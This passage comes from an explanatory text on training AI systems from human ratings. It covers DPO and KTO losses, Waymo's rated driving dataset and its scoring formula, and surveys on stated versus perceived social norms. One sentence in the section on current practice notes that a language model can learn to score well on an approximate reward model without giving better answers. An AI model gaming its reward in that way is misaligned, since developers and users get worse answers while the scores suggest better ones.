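where Z depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r = β log m + β log Z, so the policy itself indicates what reward it would be best for. The rewards of two answers to the same prompt differ by β log m₁ − β log m₂, because Z cancels.

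DPO also assumes that a rater prefers one answer to another with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Training can then fit the policy to the raters' choices without a separate reward model. A single rated answer isn't enough for this, because nothing would cancel the unknown Z.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO's reference point is z, which is the average of β log m over the answers that the model now gives. The losses are:

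- **DPO, for a pair:** −log σ(β log m_liked − β log m_disliked)
- **KTO, for a liked answer:** 1 − σ(β log m − z)
- **KTO, for a disliked answer:** 1 − σ(z − β log m)

None of these can fall below zero, so the runaway loss is gone.

The slope of each loss is how strongly training pushes an answer's log-probability, up if raters liked the answer and down if they didn't. With β = 1 and z = 0, DPO pushes both answers in a pair with the same strength, m_disliked / (m_liked + m_disliked), while KTO pushes each answer separately, with strength m/(1 + m)². The table tracks one liked and one disliked answer to the same prompt.

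| m of liked answer | m of disliked answer | DPO push on each | KTO push on liked | KTO push on disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

(Developers often set β nearer 0.1, which makes the pushes weaker and much slower to change.)

In the second row, the probability of the disliked answer is already close to zero, and both methods barely push it down any further. Simply giving that answer a negative weight would have kept pushing it down at full strength.

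In the third row, the model has become less likely to give either answer. The DPO loss is fairly low here because the disliked answer's probability has fallen further. Training with DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making the liked answer less likely. KTO still pushes the liked answer's probability up almost as strongly as it did at the start.

In the last row, the disliked answer has become 20 times as likely, perhaps because other examples support it. KTO hardly pushes it down, whereas DPO pushes almost as hard as it can. KTO's weak push limits the damage if the label was a mistake, but if the label was right, KTO does little to correct the answer that most needs it.

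KTO also differs from the weighting methods at the stop sign, because it depends much less on how common rolling is. If 30% of the labels on rolled stops are "desirable" and 70% are "undesirable", training pushes the probability of rolling down more often than up, whether 70% of drivers roll or 99.5% do. With enough training, the car will almost never roll, although it would learn this more slowly at 99.5%. But KTO would also remove the safe overtaking of the cyclist if raters gave it the same labels, and at the remote junction it still wouldn't indicate what to do instead of rolling.

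KTO allows a separate loss multiplier for each label, which helps when one label is scarce. LaMDA's safety data had 41,810 safe replies and 6,538 unsafe ones. If a developer used these labels for KTO, multiplying the loss on the unsafe replies by about 6.4 would give both groups the same total weight.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though KTO uses less information. But they got much of their data by splitting preference pairs into single answers, so "desirable" in those data meant that a rater had preferred the answer to one particular alternative. A rater who sees an answer alone has to use some other standard and might label it differently.

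### When the model writes the examples

The raters at the junction judged other people's actions. For FeedME and LaMDA, raters mostly judged model-written text, so their ratings could change which examples the next raters saw.

Suppose that raters score the cloned car's own stops, and the designer retrains it on them with the ratings as weights. The first round cuts rolling from 70% to 43.75%, just as weighting the human recordings did. The next clips come from the improved car, which rolls less often, so repeating the process reduces rolling further, to 21% after the second round, 8% after the third and 3% after the fourth. Rating the human recordings again would not help, because they never change.

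Mistakes build up in the same way. With the mistaken rating of 0.3 for overtaking the cyclist, the car would go from overtaking in 10% of encounters to about one in 730 after four rounds. Raters would then hardly ever see the manoeuvre, so they would have few chances to correct the mistake even if they realised it. A fixed set of human recordings would still contain examples of overtaking.

Raters also can't approve of something the model never does, such as coming to a full stop at the remote junction. This is a good reason to mix the model's own examples with human demonstrations, as FeedME did.

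Human demonstrations aren't always better training data than a model's own outputs. Chen and colleagues had people write comments on what was wrong with a language model's programs that had failed automatic tests. A second model used the comments to revise the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the revisions that passed the tests. It then solved 36% of 100 test problems at the first attempt, compared with 26% without fine-tuning and 22% after fine-tuning on the correct solutions supplied with the problems.

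Fine-tuning on correct human answers made the model slightly worse, while fine-tuning on corrected versions of its own answers helped a lot. A likely reason is that the revised programs were closer to how the model already wrote, so it could learn the correction without learning a new style. Fine-tuning on programs that people had repaired by hand also did worse than the full method. The filter was a pass-or-fail test of each program, which is far more reliable than a labeller's opinion. If the ratings were mistaken, the model would presumably learn the mistakes just as easily, because they would also be in its own style.

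### Rated examples in current practice

Developers still use FeedME's basic idea in rejection sampling, where they generate several answers to each prompt, score them and fine-tune the model on the best. A reward model usually scores the answers, so people's judgements affect the training data indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models after pretraining, still has a chapter on rejection sampling.

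Lambert doubts that copying good answers is enough. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many papers claimed that a limited amount of ordinary fine-tuning could come close to RLHF. According to Lambert, later work has repeatedly found that developers can't easily do without RLHF and related methods. Lambert says this is because ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce particular words, whereas RLHF trains it on judgments of whole answers and also uses bad answers to show it what to avoid.

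This is evidence against relying on filtering alone, but it doesn't show that penalties explain RLHF's advantage. RLHF also uses fresh samples from the model and comparisons between answers, and any of the three could be the reason. But Lambert notes that RLHF takes more computing power, data and time than ordinary fine-tuning, and can introduce a bias related to the length of answers. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a language model can also learn to score well on it without giving better answers. A simple filter is less prone to this problem, since the model only copies existing answers, which developers can read.

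Lambert divides current training into three kinds. Ordinary fine-tuning mainly teaches the format of an answer, preference fine-tuning mainly shapes style and subtle preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the model on tasks where the answer can be checked. In this scheme, people's approval matters most for the style of an answer, because no program can check it. Raters also have the most room to disagree about style.

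Of the methods that train directly on people's judgements without a separate reward model, Lambert gives only DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, its own section. Pairs therefore still seem to be the standard kind of data, though this doesn't show that they work better. Single labels are easier to collect, because a pair requires two answers to the same prompt, and a user who presses a thumbs-up button has usually seen only one. Ordinary recordings of human behaviour rarely provide pairs either. A clip shows what one driver did at one moment, and there is seldom a recording of another driver in exactly the same situation.

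## Driving logs rated by human judges: the Waymo end-to-end dataset

Driving logs contain few alternatives to what the car did, so Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had a model generate other actions the car could have taken at the same moment and asked people to score them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting public dataset, which several research teams have since used to train driving systems.

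The Waymo end-to-end dataset contains 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare situations such as a flock of birds in the road or a scooter falling over in front of the car. Waymo found them by searching its driving logs with automatic rules and a language model. In a check on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, and people kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Humans drove in some recordings and Waymo's software drove in others, so a system that imitates the recordings is partly imitating that software.

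The dataset has 2,037 recordings for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Waymo withholds the end of each test recording and has released ratings only for the validation recordings.

### How the trajectories get their scores

A trajectory, here, is a planned path for the next five seconds, including the timing. Waymo produces three rated trajectories per recording:

1. A labeller watches the recording and picks the critical moment, which is the earliest frame where the event is visible and the car has begun to respond.
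2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment.
3. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then samples a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
4. A labeller chooses three. At least one has to be appropriate driving, and the other two should show different behaviour that may be worse.
5. The labeller scores each one from 0 to 10.

Every trajectory starts with 10 points, and trained raters deduct points on five dimensions:

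| Dimension | What the rater looks for | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions, near misses and other unsafe conditions | 2 |
| Legality | Breaches of traffic law, including around emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Late responses to events | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Unnecessary, sudden or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes, overreaction to distant road users | 1 |

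The deductions add up, and raters can take off more when several faults occur together. At least one of the three trajectories has to score above 6. (Xu, Lin and colleagues also describe 6 itself as the minimum for safe and feasible driving, and some of the best trajectories have exactly that score.)

This procedure can supply a trajectory that raters approve of when the recording has none. At the remote junction where every driver rolled through the stop sign, a generated trajectory could come to a full stop and a rater could give it a 10. But the scores can't show how often real driving deserves disapproval, because labellers deliberately included worse options.

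The deductions also produce some odd comparisons. A rolled stop that endangers nobody loses 2 points for legality and scores 8, the same as a legal trajectory that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rolled stop gets 0.8 and the full stop gets 1, so a clone weighted by these ratings would still roll through the quiet junction 65% of the time, compared with 70% for a plain clone. A filter that kept everything above 6 would keep both kinds of stop.

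### Why Waymo did not use distance from the logged drive

The usual way to score a planned trajectory is average distance error (ADE), the average distance between the planned positions and those in a reference trajectory, such as the one the car drove. Xu, Lin and colleagues object that several trajectories can be reasonable at the same moment. If the recorded driver waited behind a cyclist, a safe overtake would get a large error, while a plan that followed the driver's path but braked slightly too late might get a small one.

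In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a logged trajectory is what one driver did under one set of interactions, and that it may stop being feasible or desirable once the car has drifted slightly from it.

Another option is to simulate the plan and automatically check it for collisions, progress and comfort. That requires someone to label the position and movement of everything nearby, which is impractical for a flock of birds. Automatic checks also tend to penalise a car for leaving the road, even to avoid a crash. A human rater can recognise that the manoeuvre was justified.

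### The Rater Feedback Score

A new system's plan will rarely match one of the three rated trajectories exactly, so Waymo needs a rule for transferring the ratings to it. The Rater Feedback Score compares positions three and five seconds ahead. For a trajectory with rating s, it gives the plan

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0),

where d is the larger of two ratios: the sideways error divided by the sideways tolerance, and the forward or backward error divided by its tolerance. Within the tolerances, d is at most 1 and the plan gets the full rating. Outside them, its score falls tenfold for each further unit of d.

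At initial speeds of 11 metres per second (25 mph) or more, the tolerances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. They shrink steadily at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 metres per second. The plan gets the highest of its three scores at each time. The formula averages these two scores and raises any result below 4 to 4.

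In an invented example, a car travelling at 11 metres per second comes up behind a cyclist. Raters give 10 to a wide overtake, 8 to waiting behind and 6 to a tight overtake. The new system plans an overtake between the wide and tight ones, but close to the tight one.

| Rated trajectory | Rating | Error at 3 s | Score at 3 s | Error at 5 s | Score at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide overtake | 10 | 0.7 m sideways | 10 | 2.7 m sideways | 3.2 |
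| Waiting behind | 8 | 10 m lengthways | 0.3 | 22 m lengthways | 0.1 |
| Tight overtake | 6 | 0.4 m sideways | 6 | 0.5 m sideways | 6 |

The highest scores are 10 and 6, so the plan gets 8, even though it is closer to the tight overtake at both times. *NTR* (2026), which presents a competing system, instead describes the rule as giving the plan the rating of the closest trajectory, which would be 6 here. The difference matters whenever an approved trajectory and a disapproved one lie close together.

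A rater can tell a full stop from a slow roll at a stop sign, but the two trajectories are so close together that the formula often gives them the same score. Suppose two cars approach at 6.2 metres per second (14 mph). One brakes to a halt at the line, waits a second and pulls away, while the other slows to 2 metres per second and creeps across without stopping. With ordinary braking, the creeping car is about 1.3 metres ahead after three seconds and 4.7 metres ahead after five. The tolerances at that speed are 3 and 5.4 metres, so if the full stop was rated 10, the creeping car gets 10 too. It would get 10 even if a rater had seen that exact manoeuvre and given it 8, because the formula takes the highest score.

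The floor of 4 loses information at the low end of the scale. A plan that matches a trajectory rated 1 gets a 4, and so does an excellent manoeuvre that resembles none of the three rated trajectories. A system trained on this score therefore can't learn to distinguish behaviour that raters rated poorly from behaviour they never saw.

### How the logged drives score, and how systems rank

Raters scored only the generated trajectories, but the formula can also score the logged drives. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report an average of 8.13 for the logged drives in the validation set. A logged drive may lose points because of real faults in the driving, or because it was good but fell outside the tolerances of all three rated trajectories.

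Xu, Lin and colleagues compared the Rater Feedback Score with ADE across 19 submitted systems and found only a mild correlation. One system, WayNet, was among the best on ADE but well below most others on the rater score. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NORD*, give both measures for six systems, including their own:

| System | Rater Feedback Score | Distance error at 3 s | Rank by distance |
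|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.986 | 1.21 m | 1 |
| HMVLM | 7.736 | 1.33 m | 4 |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 1.36 m | 6 |
| NoRD | 7.709 | 1.25 m | 2 |
| UniPlan | 7.692 | 1.31 m | 3 |
| AutoVLA | 7.556 | 1.35 m | 5 |

The two measures rank the systems differently in 5 of the 15 pairs. Several rater scores are almost tied, however, and the 0.008-point gap between DiffusionLTF and NoRD means very little. Xu, Lin and colleagues list UniPlan at 7.779, which would move it from fifth place to second.

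On this benchmark, ADE measures the distance to the highest-rated trajectory, as *FROST-Drive* (2026) explains. ADE and the Rater Feedback Score therefore both depend on the ratings, so their disagreement is not between what raters approve of and what drivers do. They disagree because the Rater Feedback Score also uses the other two ratings, tolerates small errors and limits the penalty for large ones.

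Xu, Lin and colleagues also support their score by showing that it rises as they improve a simple model. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 when they trained the model on rare situations, to 7.30 when they gave it more cameras, and to 7.39 when they let it sample several plans. This is reassuring, but it mostly shows that the score moves in the direction engineers expected, not that people would approve more of the resulting driving.

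### Ratings as a reward: Poutine

Poutine is a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes in images and text. Rowe and colleagues first trained it by imitation on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare situations from Waymo. A larger model wrote explanations of the drivers' actions, and Poutine learned to produce these as well. After imitation alone, it scored 8.12 on the validation set, almost the same as the logged drives, as successful imitation should.

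The researchers then used the 479 rated moments for reinforcement learning, with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. For each moment, the model proposes eight plans. Training makes a plan more likely if it scores above the average of the eight, and less likely if it scores below. A plan that scores 8 becomes less likely when the others score 10, and a plan that scores 6 becomes more likely when the others get the minimum score. Interpreting feedback as an advantage in this way lets a score that is never negative work as a penalty.

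On the hidden test set, this raised the score from 7.91 to 7.99. The gain is only 1%, but it took fewer than 500 rated moments, and Poutine won the competition that Waymo (2025) held on the dataset that spring. In a separate experiment, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of the moments and tested on the other 63. The score improved there too, so the model wasn't simply memorising the rated examples.

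A competing system, AutoVLA, also used reinforcement learning but with ADE as the reward, and improved less. Xu, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reward, which is plausible, although the two systems also differed in their training data and prompts. We should also expect a system trained on a score to do better on that score. The hidden test prevents Poutine from learning the answers, but it uses the same rubric and formula. A more convincing test would show new raters Poutine's plans from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which were which.

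The method is much less sensitive than weighted cloning to how common a behaviour is in the recordings, provided that the model sometimes produces the approved behaviour. At the quiet junction, a clone that stops 30% of the time would include at least one full stop among its eight plans 94% of the time. If it stopped only 0.5% of the time, as drivers in Tesla's data reportedly do, the figure would be about 4%, so training would rarely have a full stop to reward. Even when one of the plans is a full stop, it might not outscore a slow creep because of the tolerances.

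Rawal and colleagues found another way the ratings can lose influence. The usual algorithm divides each plan's advantage by the spread of scores within its group, so a moment where the plans barely differ counts as much as one where some are safe and others crash. They trained a weak imitation model on a different driving benchmark, with an automatic score as the reward. The usual algorithm improved the model's score by 0.7%, while a version without the division improved it by 11.7%. They then used the version without the division on about 450 of Waymo's rated moments to produce NoRD.

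### Imitating the best trajectory, then training on pairs: VL-DPO

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) used the ratings as a filter. They started with a model already trained on a large internal dataset to predict traffic, then trained it to imitate only the highest-rated of the three trajectories at each moment. Next they applied DPO to pairs of plans.

For their main method, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, to create the pairs. The human ratings could also supply pairs, since three scores give three comparisons. They gave the model camera images and 12 plans generated by the driving model, and had it work through a list of questions about the scene and pick one plan. They then paired that plan with each of the other 11.

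| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Distance error over 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.20 m |
| DPO on Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then DPO on human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then DPO on Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The final method scored 4.07% higher than imitation alone, but no human made the comparisons it used. When the pairs came from the human ratings, the improvement was about 2.2%.

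The table also does not show that Gemini is a better judge than the raters. Gemini's preferences provided 11 pairs per moment, against 3 from the raters, and compared plans that the driving model itself had produced. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that the larger number of comparisons gave the model more information about what to avoid, and that the human preferences may be noisy. The human pairs gave the lower distance error. A fairer comparison would have raters and Gemini choose from the same 12 plans.

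Another reason to doubt that Gemini's judgement explains the whole gain is that the plans it chose scored 7.30 on average, barely above the 7.23 for the original model's most probable plans. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues explain that a plan already within the tolerances can improve without gaining points, and Gemini's choices did cut the distance error by 7.8%. Still, training on those choices after imitation added 0.32 points, more than four times their 0.07-point advantage. Some of that might come from DPO concentrating the model on fewer kinds of plan. Repeating the training with randomly chosen winners would show how much Gemini's choices mattered.

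The imitation step added even more, 0.55 points, and its training targets did come from human ratings. But the original model had not been trained on this dataset, so part of the gain could have come from practice with rare situations. Training the model to imitate the logged drives from the same moments would separate the two effects. Outside teams can't easily repeat the full experiment, because Waymo hasn't released ratings for the training recordings and the model also used data from Waymo's own systems, such as road maps and traffic-light states.

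The pairs also treat every plan that Gemini passed over as the worse one, including plans that a rater might have given a 9. The scores from 0 to 10 show which plans were acceptable, while comparing a plan with 11 alternatives only identifies a favourite.

### The best scores by late 2026

Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. Waymo ranks systems by their average score over 11 types of situation. It limits teams to six test submissions every 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a system to the hidden ratings by trial and error.

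Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, list the best published results on the hidden test. Their own system leads with 8.135, followed by DriveMA-4B with 8.079, NTR with 8.046 and RAP with 8.043. Poutine, which won in 2025 with 7.986, is now fifth.

Seo and Joa started from Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a trajectory. They left the model unchanged and trained a small controller that sets how strongly the written reasoning influences the plan. They trained the controller on 120 of Waymo's rated moments and tested it on 358 others, where it raised the score from 8.24 to 8.30. This gain is about as large as Poutine's from reinforcement learning. In both cases, most of the final score came from a model trained without the ratings.

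The leading system scored 8.135 and the logged drives scored 8.13, but this doesn't show that the system drives better, because its score comes from the hidden test set and theirs comes from the validation set. The test set seems harder, since Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation set after imitation but 7.91 on the test set. If the logged drives' score fell by as much, it would be about 7.9. The leading system would then be ahead, but only on a measure that it was partly trained to maximise.

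NoRD also scored below its average in some situations. It scored 8.31 on manoeuvres within a single lane but 6.53 on the "Spotlight" situations, which Waymo selected as especially challenging.

### What the ratings leave out

Waymo's raters apply a rubric, much as LaMDA's raters applied Google's safety rules. The rubric largely replaces a question whose wording could affect people's answers. A rolled stop at an empty junction should lose 2 points whether the rater thinks it is fine or disgraceful. This probably makes the scores more consistent but also hides what raters privately approve of.

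The rubric also gives no credit for courtesy. A driver who slows to let someone merge, or to avoid splashing a pedestrian, might lose a point for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. The formula uses one score per trajectory, so any disagreement among raters about such cases is lost before training.

Raters watch from outside the car, with more information than a driver has. Their software shows the map, the positions of nearby road users and each candidate trajectory, and they can move forward in time to see what everyone did next. This should help them spot dangers, which brings their ratings closer to sincere endorsement, but hindsight can also distort their judgment. If a pedestrian stopped at the kerb, slowing down for her may look overcautious, although it was sensible before anyone could know she would stop. The raters also don't feel the braking, so a passenger might judge the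 same five seconds differently.

No car drove most of these trajectories. The raters compare each one with a recording in which other road users were reacting to a different manoeuvre. For example, a cyclist who held a steady line while the car waited behind might have wobbled if the car had squeezed past. Xu, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that testing plans without driving them is a limitation, and say that simulating the cameras realistically would have cost too much. Guan and colleagues recommend separating claims based on human preferences from claims about how a system performs when its own actions affect what happens next.

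The cyclist doesn't rate the overtake either, and neither do pedestrians or the drivers waiting behind. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their method with a pedestrian who has nearly finished crossing the road away from a crossing. The earlier models are cautious, while the new one drives on more efficiently, which the researchers regard as more human-like. The pedestrian might have preferred the extra caution. Injunctive norms belong to the whole community, so the people the car passes should have some say in them, and a company's trained raters can only guess at those people's views.

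Finally, the dataset is poorly suited to correcting everyday habits because Waymo deliberately removed ordinary driving, where people most often do things they condemn, such as speeding or texting at the wheel. Ratings of a car's response to a falling scooter are valuable for safety, but they are little help in deciding whether the car should copy the 70% of drivers who roll through a quiet stop sign.

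## What people say when asked to approve: two studies of stated norms

Waymo's raters take off points for listed faults, which treats a judgement of the driving as a sum of smaller judgements about its features. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this idea in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They asked some people whether an item had certain features, and others whether it broke a rule that mentions only those features. Logically the answers should match, but more items broke the rule according to the answers about features than according to the direct judgements.

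### Reporting a feature and judging a violation

Balagopalan and colleagues made up four rules. An item breaks a rule if it has any of three features.

| Dataset | Features that break the rule | Extra violations from factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (an office or school dress code) | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meal (a school meal policy) | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
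| Pet (dogs in an apartment building) | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment (an online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion and so on; threats; obscenity | Under 8 points |

Each dataset had 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people judged each one under each condition, which gave 40,000 judgements per condition. In total, 3,373 people from the US and Canada took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The factual group answered three yes/no questions about the features and never saw the rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting any "yes" as a violation. The normative group read the rule, decided whether each item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their decision.

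The last column of the table gives the average gap between the two groups, but some items showed much larger gaps than others. The groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. They differed significantly on 63% of the meals that the factual group had found hard to agree on.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether the normative group answered differently because it knew more about the purpose of the judgement, since an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office and not much for a beach. They gave a third group the factual questions along with the setting, and this group's answers still differed significantly from the normative group's. Neither mentioning violation or compliance in the question nor changing the order in which people judged the rule and the features made a significant difference.

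Combining three answers may account for part of the gap. If people wrongly report an absent feature 5% of the time, an item with none of the three features will be counted as breaking the rule 14% of the time, whereas someone who judges the item as a whole makes only one judgment that could be wrong. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to report the feature itself.

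Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could harm someone. A wrong verdict may blame a person unfairly, whereas a wrong factual answer only misdescribes a photo. This is plausible, although the gap was widest for school meals and dogs, where unfair blame seems less of a worry than for someone's clothes or comments. The researchers also chose items that arguably had at least one of the features, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary set of recordings, where most cases are clear.

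The gap also appeared in trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested them on new items, using the normative group's verdicts as the correct answers. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On the comments dataset, using a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while switching from factual labels to verdicts improved it by 5.5%, though results varied a lot between training runs.

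A designer's penalty based on factual labels will tend to be harsher than the judgement it stands for. Take the 10% of drivers who cross the centre line to pass a cyclist. Suppose 30% of raters say this breaks a rule against going far over the line, but 50% say "yes" when asked only whether the car went far over it. The overtake then has an approval rating of 0.7 based on the verdicts, or 0.5 based on the factual answers. Waiting behind the cyclist gets 0.9 either way.

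| Training method | Overtakes, using verdicts | Overtakes, using factual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the rating | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| ContraDICE penalty, α = 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The same 20-point gap reduces overtaking by about a quarter under weighting and by more than two thirds under the penalty. An automatic check that flags every car over the line would have a similar effect, because it measures the feature without measuring whether people approve of it.

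Balagopalan and colleagues argue that the verdict is the right target when a system stands in for human judgement. This is less clear for a car that learns from recordings, because a rater might excuse the driver in the clip and still not want the car to copy him.

### What Saudi men think, and what they think other men think

Raters may also have other people's opinions in mind when they give a verdict. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) measured the gap between people's own views and the views they attribute to everyone else. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29 men in the room.

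Each man filled in an anonymous survey on his phone that asked, among questions about the job market, whether he agreed that women should be free to work outside the home. He also guessed how many of the others in the room agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. Although 87% of the men agreed, the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed half the men the true figure for their session. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Three to five months later, the survey company phoned the men to ask about their wives' work.

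| Outcome | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the job service over the gift card | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment was not statistically significant, and the last three rows rely on what the husbands reported. About a quarter of the men dropped out before the phone survey. But a separate experiment with a Saudi survey company found a similar effect without relying on husbands' reports. The company offered about 300 women a choice between a day of phone interviews from home and a better-paid day of interviews in a shopping centre. Telling them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home raised the share who chose the shopping centre from 18% to about 33%. The share who turned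 up there rose from 15% to 26%.

The 82% came from a national survey of about 1,500 men, 92% of whom underestimated other men's support. A smaller survey in 2020 found 84% support, while the average guess of others' support was 56%. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimate but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. A person can think women should be free to work and still expect that work to be bad for their children, and a single approval rating can't record both opinions.

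An agent that learned from Saudi behaviour alone would get the norm badly wrong. In the national survey, only 4% of the men had a wife working outside the home. Jobs, childcare and the women's own wishes all affect that figure, so it doesn't measure disapproval. Asking men what other men think would not have fixed the problem, because they underestimated other men's approval by about 25 points.

### How public ratings can keep an unpopular norm alive

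The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly express a preference they don't hold because they expect others to disapprove of their real one. One of his examples is the late Soviet regime, which many people opposed while believing that others supported it. Each person who hides an opinion makes it look rarer, which gives others who hold it more reason to hide it too.

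Ratings can work in the same way if raters see each other's scores. Suppose ten people rate a behaviour in turn, and eight of them privately approve of it but say so only if at least half of the earlier ratings were favourable. If the two who disapprove go first, the third rater sees two unfavourable ratings and adds another, and the rest do the same, so all ten ratings are unfavourable. If two of the eight go first instead, all eight give their real opinion.

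A learner that penalises disapproved behaviour would then almost never do something that 80% of the raters approve of. If people take the learner's behaviour as a sign of what others expect, it will also strengthen their mistaken belief about the norm.

The Saudi study supports only part of this account: most men misjudged other men's opinions, and correcting the mistake changed what some of them did. But the researchers never asked for opinions in public, so they can't say how many men would have hidden theirs. A norm like this may also persist without anyone lying, simply because people stay silent. In the 2020 survey, 59% of men said they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Those who discussed it very rarely underestimated support by 40 points on average, compared with 4 points for those who discussed it very often. Bursztyn and colleagues point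 out that causation could run either way, since a man who thinks everyone else is conservative has a reason to avoid the subject.

### Which opinion a question elicits

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes a personal normative belief, which is what I think is right, from a normative expectation, which is what I think others believe people should do. The men in Riyadh gave both, 87% for the first and 63% for the second. In her theory, people follow a social norm partly because they believe that others follow it and think they should too.

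Common rating questions differ in which of these they elicit, and some elicit neither:

| Question about a rolled stop | What an honest answer reports |
|---|---|
| Do you personally think this is right? | Personal normative belief |
| Would most people here approve of this? | Normative expectation |
| How socially appropriate is this? (paid for matching the most common answer) | Normative expectation |
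| Is this acceptable? | Either, depending on how the rater understands it |
| Would a five-star Uber driver do this? | Mostly an expectation, about what passengers approve of |
| Does this break the rule? | How the rater applies somebody else's rule |

A designer who wants to know what a group approves of should usually ask raters for their personal beliefs and average the answers. The Saudi results show that raters' estimates of the group's opinion can all be wrong in the same direction, even when the raters know each other and can win money for accuracy. Such estimates are still useful for other purposes, such as predicting whether other drivers will honk at a car that makes a full stop.

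The choice between "should" and "would" matters in a similar way. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which Bicchieri co-wrote, asked how people respond to someone who breaks a norm. Its dataset, NormReact, has 450 short scenarios, such as a man wearing his friend's underwear. Each of the 871 raters read three scenarios and said how family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would and should respond to each one. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and praising them.

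The answers to the two questions differed most clearly on gossip. Raters expected people to gossip but didn't think they should. An assistant trained on the "would" answers might therefore learn to spread rumours about people who behave badly, and human ratings would appear to support this.

Raters often thought an act was wrong without wanting anyone to respond. They judged 73% of the situations morally wrong, but "do nothing" made up 60% of the responses for strangers, 38% for acquaintances and 22% for family and close friends. Direct confrontation made up 8% for strangers and 35% for family and close friends. A low approval rating is therefore a reason for an agent not to copy the behaviour, but not a reason to scold people for it.

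Designers who replace human raters with a language model may get a different standard. Rai and colleagues gave the same questions to six models, and all of them predicted too much punishment, especially from people who don't know the offender well. The models were also worse at predicting "should" answers than "would" answers for family, friends and acquaintances. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came close to the human raters in judging how wrong the acts were, while Claude Opus 4.5 was more lenient and the three open models were harsher. The human answers are a rough benchmark, because some scenarios had only three raters and agreement between raters was moderate.

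### Four ways to recover private approval

The delivery driver privately thinks 0.6 but writes 0.3 on a form with her name on it. Rewording the question can't solve this, because she already understands it. Researchers have developed several methods for this situation, each relying on a different assumption.

Anonymity works if raters believe in it. In Riyadh, the survey company had the men's names and phone numbers but not their answers, while the researchers had the answers and only the last three digits of each phone number, so they could match the later phone calls to the original answers without learning who anyone was. Twelve pairs of men in the same session shared their last three digits, so the researchers left them out of the follow-up. Every second chair faced the back of the room so that neighbours couldn't read each other's screens. An employer who promises anonymity without such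 precautions may get the same answers as before.

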